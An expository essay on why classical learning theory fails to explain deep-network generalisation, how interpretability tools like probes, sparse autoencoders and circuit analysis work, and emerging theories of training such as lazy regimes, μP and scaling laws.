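# Theoretical limits on understanding deep neural networks and what they mean for interpretability tools

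## What it means for a network to generalise and for a tool to explain it

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, changing them a little at a time until the program's outputs match a collection of examples. Networks of this kind recognise images, translate between languages and write computer code. They also generalise, which means they perform well on new data from the same source as the training examples.

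Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight, every internal signal and every step of training. They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than opacity. Yet the AI company Anthropic introduces its interpretability research in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Someone with the complete record of a network can still be unable to predict what it will do with the next input without running it. People disagree about how far that can change, partly over facts and partly because they use the same words for different questions.

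### A network as a function

A network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the list of all the weights. A standard example is recognising handwritten digits. The MNIST dataset has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so x is a list of 784 brightness values. The network outputs ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. A small network for this task works in two steps. It first computes 100 weighted sums of the pixels and replaces any negative sum with zero. The 100 results are the activations of its hidden units, or neurons. It then computes ten weighted sums of those activations, which are the scores. Counting one added constant per sum, this network has 79,510 weights, more than the number of training images. The largest networks have many more such steps and billions of weights.

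Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The procedure computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a short way downhill:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × gradient of the loss at θ(old)

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Suppose a network has one weight, f(x; θ) = θx, and its only example is x = 2 with the right answer 6. If the loss is the squared difference, (2θ − 6)², then at θ = 1 the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With η = 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring θ closer to 3, where the loss is zero. A real network follows the same rule with all its weights at once, and the best change to any one weight depends on the current values of the others, which is the complexity Simon and colleagues have in mind.

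Training error is the average loss over the n training examples. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, give the usual definitions, which in the notation used here are:

Training error: R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Error on new data: R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)]

Generalisation gap: R(f) − R̂ₙ(f)

The symbol ℓ stands for the loss on one example, y for the right answer, and E for the average over everything the data source could produce. If the digit network misclassifies 0.5% of its training images and 2% of new ones, the gap is 1.5 percentage points. A small gap needs explaining only when the training error is also low. A network that guesses at random has a gap close to zero too, because it gets about 90% of the digits wrong on both training and new images.

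Nobody can compute R(f) exactly, because the source could produce images indefinitely. Experimenters estimate it on a test set, a batch of examples kept out of training. For a 2% error rate on 10,000 images, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.14 percentage points, so a test set gives good evidence that a network generalises, but it does not explain why. Theorists look for an explanation partly through generalisation bounds, which are proved upper limits on the gap. A test set also gives little evidence about how a network will handle an out-of-distribution input, one from a different source or of a different kind, such as a digit in a photograph of a front door.

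### Three questions that people run together

"Why does it work?" can mean "Why does training find functions that generalise?" When a network has more weights than there are training images, many settings of θ fit the training set, and some of them would do badly on new images. A good answer would cover whole families of networks, including ones that nobody has built yet. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, look for an answer in the statistics of images, such as the fact that brightness tends to change slowly from one pixel to the next except at the edges of objects.

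It can also be a question about what function one finished network has learned. In a sense the weights are the answer, because they fix the output for every input. A table of every input and its output would also be an answer, but it would be too long to write down. Even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, roughly 10²³⁶. People who ask this question want a description far shorter than the table and far easier to use than the weights.

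The question can also be about a single output, such as why the network labelled this image a 7 or turned down this loan application. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish questions about a particular decision from questions about how a network solves a whole class of problems. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, is the attempt to describe a trained network's internal parts and how they interact to produce behaviour. It mainly addresses the broader kind of question.

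Answering one question does not necessarily answer the others. Batterman and Woodward allow that the features of data that make generalisation possible may be too intricate to translate into any category a human would recognise. A correct theory of generalisation might then do little for someone who wants a decision explained. They also think it "far from obvious" that explaining decisions would reveal why networks work as well as they do.

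Suppose that every 7 in the digit collection, in both the training and test images, passed through a faulty scanner that left a faint smudge in the top left corner. A network could learn to recognise 7s mainly by the smudge. Its test error would be low and its gap tiny, so it would meet the exact definition of generalising, from smudged scans to other smudged scans. A theorist might even correctly explain why training settles on such an easy cue. But a bank that uses the network to read cheques would not learn from any of this that the network relies on the smudge, and someone would have to examine the network itself to find out.

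### The tools

Most tools for explaining a network produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour produced after training by a method that played no part in it. The smudge network can serve as an example for each of these tools.

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. The simplest version blanks out a patch of the image and measures how much the output changes. Suppose the network gives an image a score of 0.97 for "7", which drops to 0.41 without the smudge and to 0.90 without the digit's top bar. The smudge then gets an attribution of 0.56 and the bar 0.07. Another version uses the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. It needs less computation, because one calculation covers all 784 pixels, but it describes only the effect of very small changes to that one image.

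A probe is a small classifier that reads a chosen property from a network's internal activity. To build one, a researcher runs several thousand images through the network, saves the 100 activations for each, labels each image as smudged or not, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the activations. If it succeeds on images it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the smudge. Further experiments are needed to tell whether the network uses that information.

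A probe also requires the researcher to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not, or at least not in advance. It is a second network that rewrites internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. For the digit network it might approximate the list of activations h as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₁₀₀₀d₁₀₀₀

where each d is a fixed pattern over the 100 hidden units and nearly all of the coefficients a are zero for any given image. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the use of many items at once. The dictionary is larger than the number of neurons because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. Afterwards a researcher looks at the images that switch on item 212, say, notices that they all have smudges, and labels it accordingly. The label is a human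 judgement, and whatever the approximation leaves out goes unlabelled.

Circuit analysis tries to identify the computation a network performs. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that, according to the analyst, carries out one computation. Here it might be three hidden units that respond to dark pixels in the corner and raise the score for "7". Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a test of such claims in which researchers replace the activity of every part outside the circuit with its average value and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the three units are sufficient for the behaviour. If averaging those three units instead removed the network's reliance on smudges, that would show they are necessary.

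The remaining kind of tool is an inherently interpretable model, which people build or train so that its own parts serve as the explanation. A digit reader of this kind might measure the length of the top bar, the slant of the stem and the number of closed loops, then add them up with weights that anyone can read. The smudge has no term in that sum, so it could affect the score only by distorting a measurement. Some work falls between this and post-hoc explanation. For example, Gao's team trains networks from scratch to have simpler circuits and then analyses those circuits, though Gao concedes that the results are hard to compare with work on existing models.

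### Faithfulness, prediction and explanation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes it from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that led to the output. For example, "a long bar over a slanted stem" is a plausible but mostly wrong explanation of why the smudge network labels an image a 7.

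Turning the definition into a measurement is harder, and *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) acknowledges that the field has no agreed formal version. One family of measures treats the explanation as a small model g and defines faithfulness as how closely g approximates the network f over some set X of inputs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) measures this with a loss L(f(x), g(x)) over the inputs in X, where a lower loss means a more faithful explanation. The result depends heavily on the choice of X. The rule "7 if there is a smudge, otherwise not" could match the network's output on every scan in the collection but often differ from it on photographs of front doors.

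The choice of test also matters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks a faithfulness score into a way of generating comparison inputs, a rule for judging the model's response to them, and a way of combining the results. Different choices can give opposite verdicts. Another network might output 7 whenever an image contains either the smudge or the top bar. If an image contains both, blanking out the smudge leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that the smudge is irrelevant. Blanking out everything except the smudge also leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that only the smudge matters. Both measurements are accurate, but an explanation that mentions only the smudge fails the first test and passes the second.

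*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical standard, which is that a faithful explanation should help people better predict the model's answers to similar inputs. The test compares an observer's predictions with and without the explanation. It requires no access to the model's internals and measures something users care about.

Predicting a model's behaviour is different from explaining it. Suppose two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one with a loop and the other by computing n(n + 1)/2. Their answers agree for every n, so the explanation "it uses the formula" predicts the looping program's answers perfectly, even though it is false. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* raises a related objection to tests of the explanations that language models write for their own answers. Those tests use only outputs, so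 they measure whether the outputs are consistent with one another, and a model's outputs could be consistent without reporting its actual computation. For many purposes the difference is harmless, but it matters when conditions change. At a billion additions a second, the loop would need about thirty years to reach n = 10¹⁸, while the formula would take an instant. Failed predictions are therefore strong evidence against an explanation, but successful ones do less to establish a mechanism. To establish one, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal parts, as they do when they test a circuit.

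### Four positions

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what to expect from the tools. Simon and colleagues hold that a mathematical theory of training is taking shape and can give interpretability the rigorous foundations it lacks. Sceptics reply that until someone can explain why training produces functions that generalise, inspecting a finished network can support only limited and fragile explanations of it. Gao defends the goal of understanding networks completely by studying their mechanisms directly, starting with small models and simple circuits and requiring stricter tests of faithfulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge tools by how well they perform on set tasks, for which partial understanding is often enough. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities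 update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction.

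## Why classical learning theory fails to explain deep networks

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to a sample will also work on new data from the same source. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations in the late 1960s. For decades, it provided the standard explanation of generalisation, which was that a learning method generalises when it is too inflexible to fit noise. Deep networks often generalise even though they can easily fit noise.

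### The classical explanation

Suppose someone writes down a rule for sorting images into two groups before seeing any data. The rule's training error is then an average over n independent examples, so by the law of large numbers it will be close to the rule's error on new data. This argument doesn't apply to a trained rule, because training uses those same examples to select a rule with low error on them.

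How strongly a fit to the training labels suggests a real pattern depends on how many rules the procedure can choose from. If 20 images are labelled by coin toss, a given rule has one chance in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, of matching every label. If the procedure chooses among ten rules, the chance that any of them matches is about one in 100,000. So when one of ten rules matches the real labels of 20 images, it probably reflects a real pattern rather than luck. But if the procedure can choose among all 2²⁰ ways of labelling the images, one is certain to match whatever the labels are, so the match is not evidence of a pattern.

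Most classes of functions are infinite, so theorists measure a class's flexibility instead of counting its functions. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a buyer who judges mangoes by colour and softness. If the buyer's rule must be a straight line on a chart of those two properties, the VC dimension is 3, because for any four mangoes, some division into good and bad can't be made with a line. If the rule can be a polynomial curve of any degree, the VC dimension is infinite.

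Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random signs. In the notation used earlier, with F for the class of functions that training could produce, it is

Radₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of |(1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)| ]

Each σᵢ (sigma) is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The loss ℓ lies between 0 and 1, and E averages over the random signs and over possible sets of n examples. The complexity is high if, for every choice of signs, some function in F has a high loss on the examples marked +1 and a low loss on those marked −1.

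Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, set out the theorem that connects this quantity to generalisation. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nt²),

max over f in F of |R(f) − R̂ₙ(f)| ≤ 2 Radₙ(F) + t

Here R(f) is the error on new data and R̂ₙ(f) is the training error, so the left side is the largest generalisation gap of any function in the class F. The user of the theorem chooses t, a safety margin. Theorists call this a uniform convergence bound because it covers every function in F at once, including whichever one training produces. With 10,000 examples, a complexity of 0.01 and t = 0.02, there is a more than 99.9% probability that no function in the class has a gap above 4 percentage points.

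The theorem also shows that, on average, the largest gap in the class is at least ½ Radₙ(F) minus a term that shrinks as n grows. High complexity therefore means that some function in F generalises badly, but it doesn't mean that training will pick that function.

Classical theory also covers very flexible classes of functions. For these, the learning procedure can minimise the training error plus a penalty for complexity, an approach practitioners call regularisation. A common form is weight decay, which penalises large weights. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the classical explanation is that a method generalises either because its class of functions is simple or because it gives up some fit to the training data in exchange for simplicity.

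### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether either half of that explanation applies to deep networks. They used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They replaced every training label with a class picked at random, which destroyed any relation between images and labels, and trained several standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The results below are for training without regularisation. Inception and AlexNet are reduced versions of well-known image recognition networks. The fully connected networks are of the same type as the digit network described earlier, but larger.

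| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The CIFAR10 networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

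The consequence for the bound follows from the definition of Rademacher complexity. Consider a two-class version of the task. A class of functions that can fit any labels can also produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the training images. However the coins fall, some function in the class is wrong on exactly the images marked +1, which are about half of them. Radₙ(F) is then about ½, and the bound on the gap is 2 × ½ + t, or slightly more than 1. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound gives no information. (Zhang and colleagues use a version of the definition in which the maximum is 1 rather than ½, and they conclude that the networks come close to it.)

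Experiments can test only some labellings, but Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n inputs with d numbers each. Their 50,000 CIFAR10 training images had 2,352 numbers each after cropping, so 102,352 weights would be enough. Every network in the table has more than ten times as many.

As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the experiment also shows that F is not a simple class even if it includes only the functions that training actually reaches, which might be a small part of what the network could express. The same training procedure with the same settings reached functions that fit random labels. Any quantity that depends only on the network's design and the training procedure has the same value for true and random labels, so it cannot explain why Inception's gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with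 random ones. Uniform stability, which measures how much swapping one example can change a training procedure's result, fails for this reason.

The classical explanation still fails when regularisation is taken into account. With weight decay and randomly cropped training images, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR10 was 89.05%, compared with 85.75% without them. On ImageNet the difference was larger, 77.84% against 59.80%, but even the lower figure is far above chance. Regularisation also did not always prevent memorisation. The ImageNet network fitted 91.18% of random labels with two regularisers on, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10.

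### Interpolation and double descent

A model interpolates when it fits its training data exactly. Statistics textbooks treated this as a warning sign. They described a U-shaped curve, in which error on new data falls as a model gains parameters and then rises as the model starts to fit noise.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to larger models. In one experiment they trained on 10,000 MNIST digits with a simplified two-layer network, in which the first layer is random and training sets only the output weights. Test error followed the U and then peaked at 10,000 hidden features, the smallest number at which the model could fit the training data exactly. At the peak the model was useless as a classifier. With more features the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U.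 They named this pattern double descent. For ordinary two-layer networks with 4,000 training images and ten classes, the threshold for fitting the data exactly was about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units.

Their explanation is that a model at the threshold has very few ways to fit the data, so its curve has to bend sharply to pass through every point. A larger model has many ways to fit the same points, and their fitting method picks the one with the smallest weights overall, which tends to be smooth. When they fitted ten points on a line, going from 40 features to 4,000 cut the scaled size of the weights from about 695 to 159, and the curve became visibly smoother.

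Small weights cannot fully explain why models generalize. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a linear method and got a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a standard filter, the error halved, but the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390. The two sizes are not strictly comparable because the filter changes what the weights multiply, but this also makes size hard to use as a general measure of simplicity.

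Double descent also has critics. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Alicia Curth and two co-authors argue that for several methods the second descent disappears when one counts parameters more suitably. That argument does not cover deep networks. Belkin and colleagues found double descent in random forests, which average many decision trees, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces it in linear models. Flexible models in general can therefore interpolate without harm, so a theory that covered only neural networks would miss part of the phenomenon.

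Noisy labels make the problem worse for classical bounds. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible rule has an error of 10% on new data. A network that interpolates has no training error, so the gap between its training and test error is at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it trains on. Bartlett and colleagues show that standard uniform convergence bounds also fail for excess error, which is how much worse the network does than the best possible rule. These bounds don't depend on how the inputs are distributed, so they must also hold for a test that reuses the training images with freshly drawn labels. A network that has memorised the old noise does badly on that test. Under squared error, its excess error there equals the noise level, so the bound can never be lower than that.

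The memorised noise may do almost no harm on new images. The cases that Bartlett and colleagues can analyse are mainly linear models and simplified two-layer networks. In these cases, the fitted function is the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a "spiky" part that passes through the noisy labels and has little effect elsewhere. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that deep networks work similarly.

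### Bounds that cover only what training finds

After the random-label experiment, theorists could still look for bounds that depend on the particular network that training produced, for example through the size of its weights or their distance from their starting values. Such a measure might give a better bound for a network trained on true labels than for one that had memorised random labels. Many theorists pursued this idea after 2016. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found two problems with it.

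They first checked how the new bounds changed with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until, for 99% of the training images, the score of the right digit exceeded every other score by at least 10. As the number of images n grew, test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the test error by about 70% and raise the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds rose because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data to fit. The bounds scaled better with n when training averaged the gradient over larger batches of examples, so they do not always rise this way.

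They then proved that in certain cases no refinement of the approach could work. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed list of numbers whose squares add up to 1/n. The noise is a list of D random numbers, independent of the label, each with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so their squares add up to about 32. D is much larger than n.

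The classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights become 2nu, and its noise weights become the sum of all the training examples' noise lists, each multiplied by its label. The sign of the weighted sum is the classifier's answer. Multiplying that sum by the true label gives a score that is positive when the answer is right:

- On a new example, the signal contributes 2n × 2 × (1/n) = 4. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise, so it contributes a random amount near zero. If D is 1,024 times n, that amount has a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier is wrong about once in 30,000 examples.
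- On a training example, the signal contributes 4 and the noise about 32, because the noise weights contain a copy of that example's own noise. The score is about 36.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the answer is wrong.

The classifier therefore generalises almost perfectly, yet it misclassifies every example in the noise-reversed copy of its training set. Noise of either sign is equally likely, so the reversed set had the same chance of being drawn as the original.

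A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every pairing of a function in the class with a typical training set. The bound may ignore a small fraction of training sets as unlucky, but it has to ignore the same ones for every function, and each classifier has a different bad set. Whichever sets it ignores, some classifier and its reversed set both remain. That classifier's error is close to 0 on new data and 1 on the reversed set, so the bound must be close to 1. This is true even if F contains only classifiers that training produces, all of which generalise well. The bound fails because of pairings that never occur in practice, since training on the reversed set would have produced a different classifier.

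Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell steadily with more data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. Its decision boundary ran between the spheres in most places but bulged around the training points. This result is experimental rather than proven, because nobody can write down a formula for the weights that training finds in such a network.

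The proof covers bounds that limit the gap between training error and new-data error in both directions. A bound that only stopped new-data error from exceeding training error could in principle fall outside it, though Nagarajan and Kolter show that existing bounds presented in that form do not. The proof also does not rule out success when training includes explicit regularisation. The essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* notes that two later papers avoid the failure by using an auxiliary class of functions, but its author remains pessimistic about the whole approach, because guarantees this general have to ignore the properties of the data that probably matter most.

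### Bounds computed from the training set and the trained network

Earlier tests of more than a dozen published bounds had found none that was reliably close to the true error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any formula could do better using only the training set and the learned function. The paper defines a bound as uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data source.

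There is a proof that no bound on the true error can be tight for every combination of algorithm and data source when the class of functions is large compared with the data. If the class has VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, any estimate of the true error will be off by about 1/8 or more for roughly half of a wide range of these combinations.

For example, suppose the class can label 20,000 images in every possible way, one of those labellings is chosen at random as the truth, and two algorithms train on 10,000 of the images. One algorithm happens to return the true labelling, so its error over all 20,000 is zero. The other returns an arbitrary function that fits the training labels. It is right on the 10,000 training images and wrong on about half of the others, for an error of 1/4. In both cases the formula receives a training set and a function that fits it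 perfectly, but no information about which algorithm produced the function. Whatever number it returns is therefore off by at least 1/8 for at least one of the algorithms.

Including the learning algorithm as an input to the formula helps less than one might hope. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns some part of a rich class well from limited data, then no formula can estimate its error accurately across the whole class. The algorithm does well on some data sources because it favours certain functions. When the true function is a different one that agrees with a favoured function on the training set, the algorithm returns the favoured function and makes errors elsewhere that can't be detected from the training set. For one family of tasks with 11 possible labels, any estimate will be off by about 0.45 at least 40% of the time.

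These theorems do not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset. A bound can be tight if it assumes something about the data or the algorithm, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend that theorists state such assumptions openly. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover.

### Guaranteeing generalisation and explaining it

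According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the random-label experiment refuted the claim that deep networks generalise because their class is simple or because training trades fit for simplicity. The classical theorems are mathematical results, so no experiment could refute them. They show that a simple class is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of generalisation that holds for any data source. Deep networks do not meet that condition and so lack the guarantee, but they can still generalise well, because a complex class can work on a limited range of data sources that happen to suit it. This is why Batterman and Woodward look for an explanation in the statistics of images.

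It is also possible to have a good guarantee without an explanation. For the digit network with its 2% test error, a standard inequality gives 99% confidence that the error on new digits from the same source is below 3.6%. That guarantee is far better than any the bounds above could offer, but a test set cannot show why the error is low or whether a different network would do as well.

Theorists disagree about whether bounds can explain generalization at all. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* argues that they cannot, because a bound is a theorem, and we check theorems by their proofs rather than by testing predictions. Gastpar and colleagues think a good bound can serve as a scientific theory that predicts how learning algorithms behave in a wide range of conditions. Their view seems right about the classical case, where one can vary the flexibility of the class and see the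 generalization gap change. It also implies that the complexity measure in a bound should predict changes in the gap. Most bounds for deep networks have failed this test, and many of their measures go down when the gap goes up.

Wilson argues that none of this is a crisis. He says that other bounds, some of them decades old, depend on how far one can compress the trained model rather than on whether its model class can fit noise, and that they remain informative for large networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if compressible functions happen to fit the data, and that this assumption about the world itself needs explaining.

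None of these results shows that a trained network is impossible to understand. No uniform convergence bound can explain the success of Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, yet anyone who reads its weights can see which part carries the signal, which part stores noise, and why the noise rarely matters. A reasonable explanation of this classifier can still go wrong. A description based only on its signal weights would correctly predict nearly all its answers on new data but none of its answers on the noise-reversed training set.

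## The view that a scientific theory of deep learning is forming

Simon and colleagues agree that classical theory does not explain deep networks, but they think a different kind of theory can. A generalisation bound has to hold in the worst case. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas closely by calculating an average, without proving limits for every possible arrangement of its molecules. Simon and colleagues expect a similar theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from the equations of training and predict coarse quantities, such as the average loss or the speed of learning, that experimenters can check.

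Researchers who think a scientific theory of deep learning is forming cite five kinds of evidence: simplified networks whose training equations have exact solutions, limits in which very large networks become simple, empirical laws, rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and behaviour that very different systems share.

### The order in which a linear network learns

A two-layer network without the step that replaces negative sums with zero computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. This network can represent only linear functions, so the extra layer adds nothing to what it can express. Its training is still complicated because the two sets of weights multiply each other. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training equations for an important special case.

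Suppose the network has to learn the features of a sparrow, an eagle, an oak and a pine. All four items share four features, the animals share four more, the plants share a different four, and each item has one feature of its own. A table of these items and their features breaks down into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. The mode shared by all four items has strength 5, the one that separates animals from plants has strength 3, and the ones that separate sparrow from eagle and oak from pine each have strength 1.

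For each mode the network needs a weight a into the hidden layer and a weight b out of it, with ab = s. If the weights start small, equal and suitably lined up, the modes don't interfere with one another, and the product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ (tau) is 1 divided by the learning rate. Growth is slow while u is small, then speeds up, then levels off as u approaches s. If u starts at u₀, the mode is half learned at time

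t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With u₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned the common features at 0.85τ, the difference between animals and plants at 1.33τ, and the difference between sparrow and eagle at 3.45τ. At 2.1τ it has learned 99% of the animal-plant difference but only 6% of the sparrow-eagle difference. The loss would show plateaus with sudden improvements between them, as is also common in practical networks.

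The network learns strong patterns first because of the training procedure; the loss function does not specify an order. When many solutions fit the data equally well, this kind of preference can determine which one training finds, an effect theorists call implicit bias. It could help generalisation if the weak patterns in a dataset are mostly noise, since a network whose training stops early will have learned little of them.

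Saxe and colleagues tested their solution on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely. So did a nonlinear network, although the researchers warn that this result probably depends on the task. The theory also requires the strengths of the patterns as inputs, which are easy to calculate for four items and a table of features.

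### Lazy networks and networks that learn features

Very wide networks simplify in a different way. Take a network with n hidden units and the output

f(x) = n^(−p) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

where φ replaces negative numbers with zero and p is a choice the designer makes. If training moves every weight by a small amount δ in a helpful direction, the n effects add up, and the output changes by about n^(1−p) δ. To change the output by about 1, the weights therefore have to move by about n^(p−1).

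The natural choice is p = ½. At the start the weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum has a size of about √n, which this choice scales back to about 1. But then each weight moves only about 1/√n, or 0.001 in a network with a million hidden units. As n grows, the movement shrinks to nothing, even though the output changes as much as it needs to. Theorists call these networks lazy. A lazy network stays close to a straight-line approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

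f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight. Training becomes a form of linear regression, and theorists can predict the network's test error accurately. With p = 1, each weight has to move by about 1 however wide the network is, so the hidden units change to fit the data. Theorists call this the rich or feature-learning regime.

The difference affects what someone can learn by inspecting a network. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the loss fell, and the 200 units grew and clustered around the directions of the three. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the units barely moved from their random starting points. Someone examining individual units could have found the three directions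 in the first network but little besides random numbers in the second.

Practical networks are finite and do learn features. Many theorists assume that these networks approximate infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely.

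### Transferring learning rates across widths

This theory has been useful in practice for setting learning rates. A hidden unit in a wide network sums n activations, and a popular training method called Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If those movements align with the activations, their effects add together and change the sum by about nη. At η = 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 8 at width 8,192, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network can be far too large for the wide one. Dividing η by the width keeps the change constant. A set of rules called the Maximal Update Parameterisation, or μP, makes this adjustment for hidden weights and related ones for the other layers.

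*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested these rules. For an image classifier with conventional settings, the best learning rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192, but it hardly changed under μP. The researchers then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as training the larger model.

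The reason for that success is now in doubt, although it looks like a striking confirmation of the theory. In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured the ratio of how well a layer's weight updates line up with its inputs to how well its weights do. The theory assumes that this ratio grows with the square root of the width. In the language models they trained, it soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, the updates should be the same fraction of the weights in wide and narrow networks, but μP would make that fraction smaller in wide ones.

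Learning rates still transferred because of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The size of updates relative to the weights settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. One version of weight decay raises λ by the same factor by which μP lowers η, so the relative size of the updates stays the same at every width. Transfer worked well with that version and poorly with the standard one. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly gives wide networks a gentler start, and that an explicit schedule of low initial learning rates can largely replace it. So the theory produced a useful rule, but its explanation seems to hold only early in training. Simon and colleagues concede that the mathematics of infinite width does not fully account for the rule's success.

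### Scaling laws and the edge of stability

The best-known empirical laws of deep learning relate a language model's average loss to its size and its training data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use the version known as the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to experiments. By one estimate, β is 0.37, which means that training on ten times as much text cuts the last term by 57%.

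The law also shows how to spend a fixed budget. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a larger model leaves room for less data. Minimising L for a given budget C gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Because α and β are similar, N and D should grow roughly as √C. With a hundred times the computation, one should train a model ten times as large on ten times the text, keeping about 20 tokens per weight.

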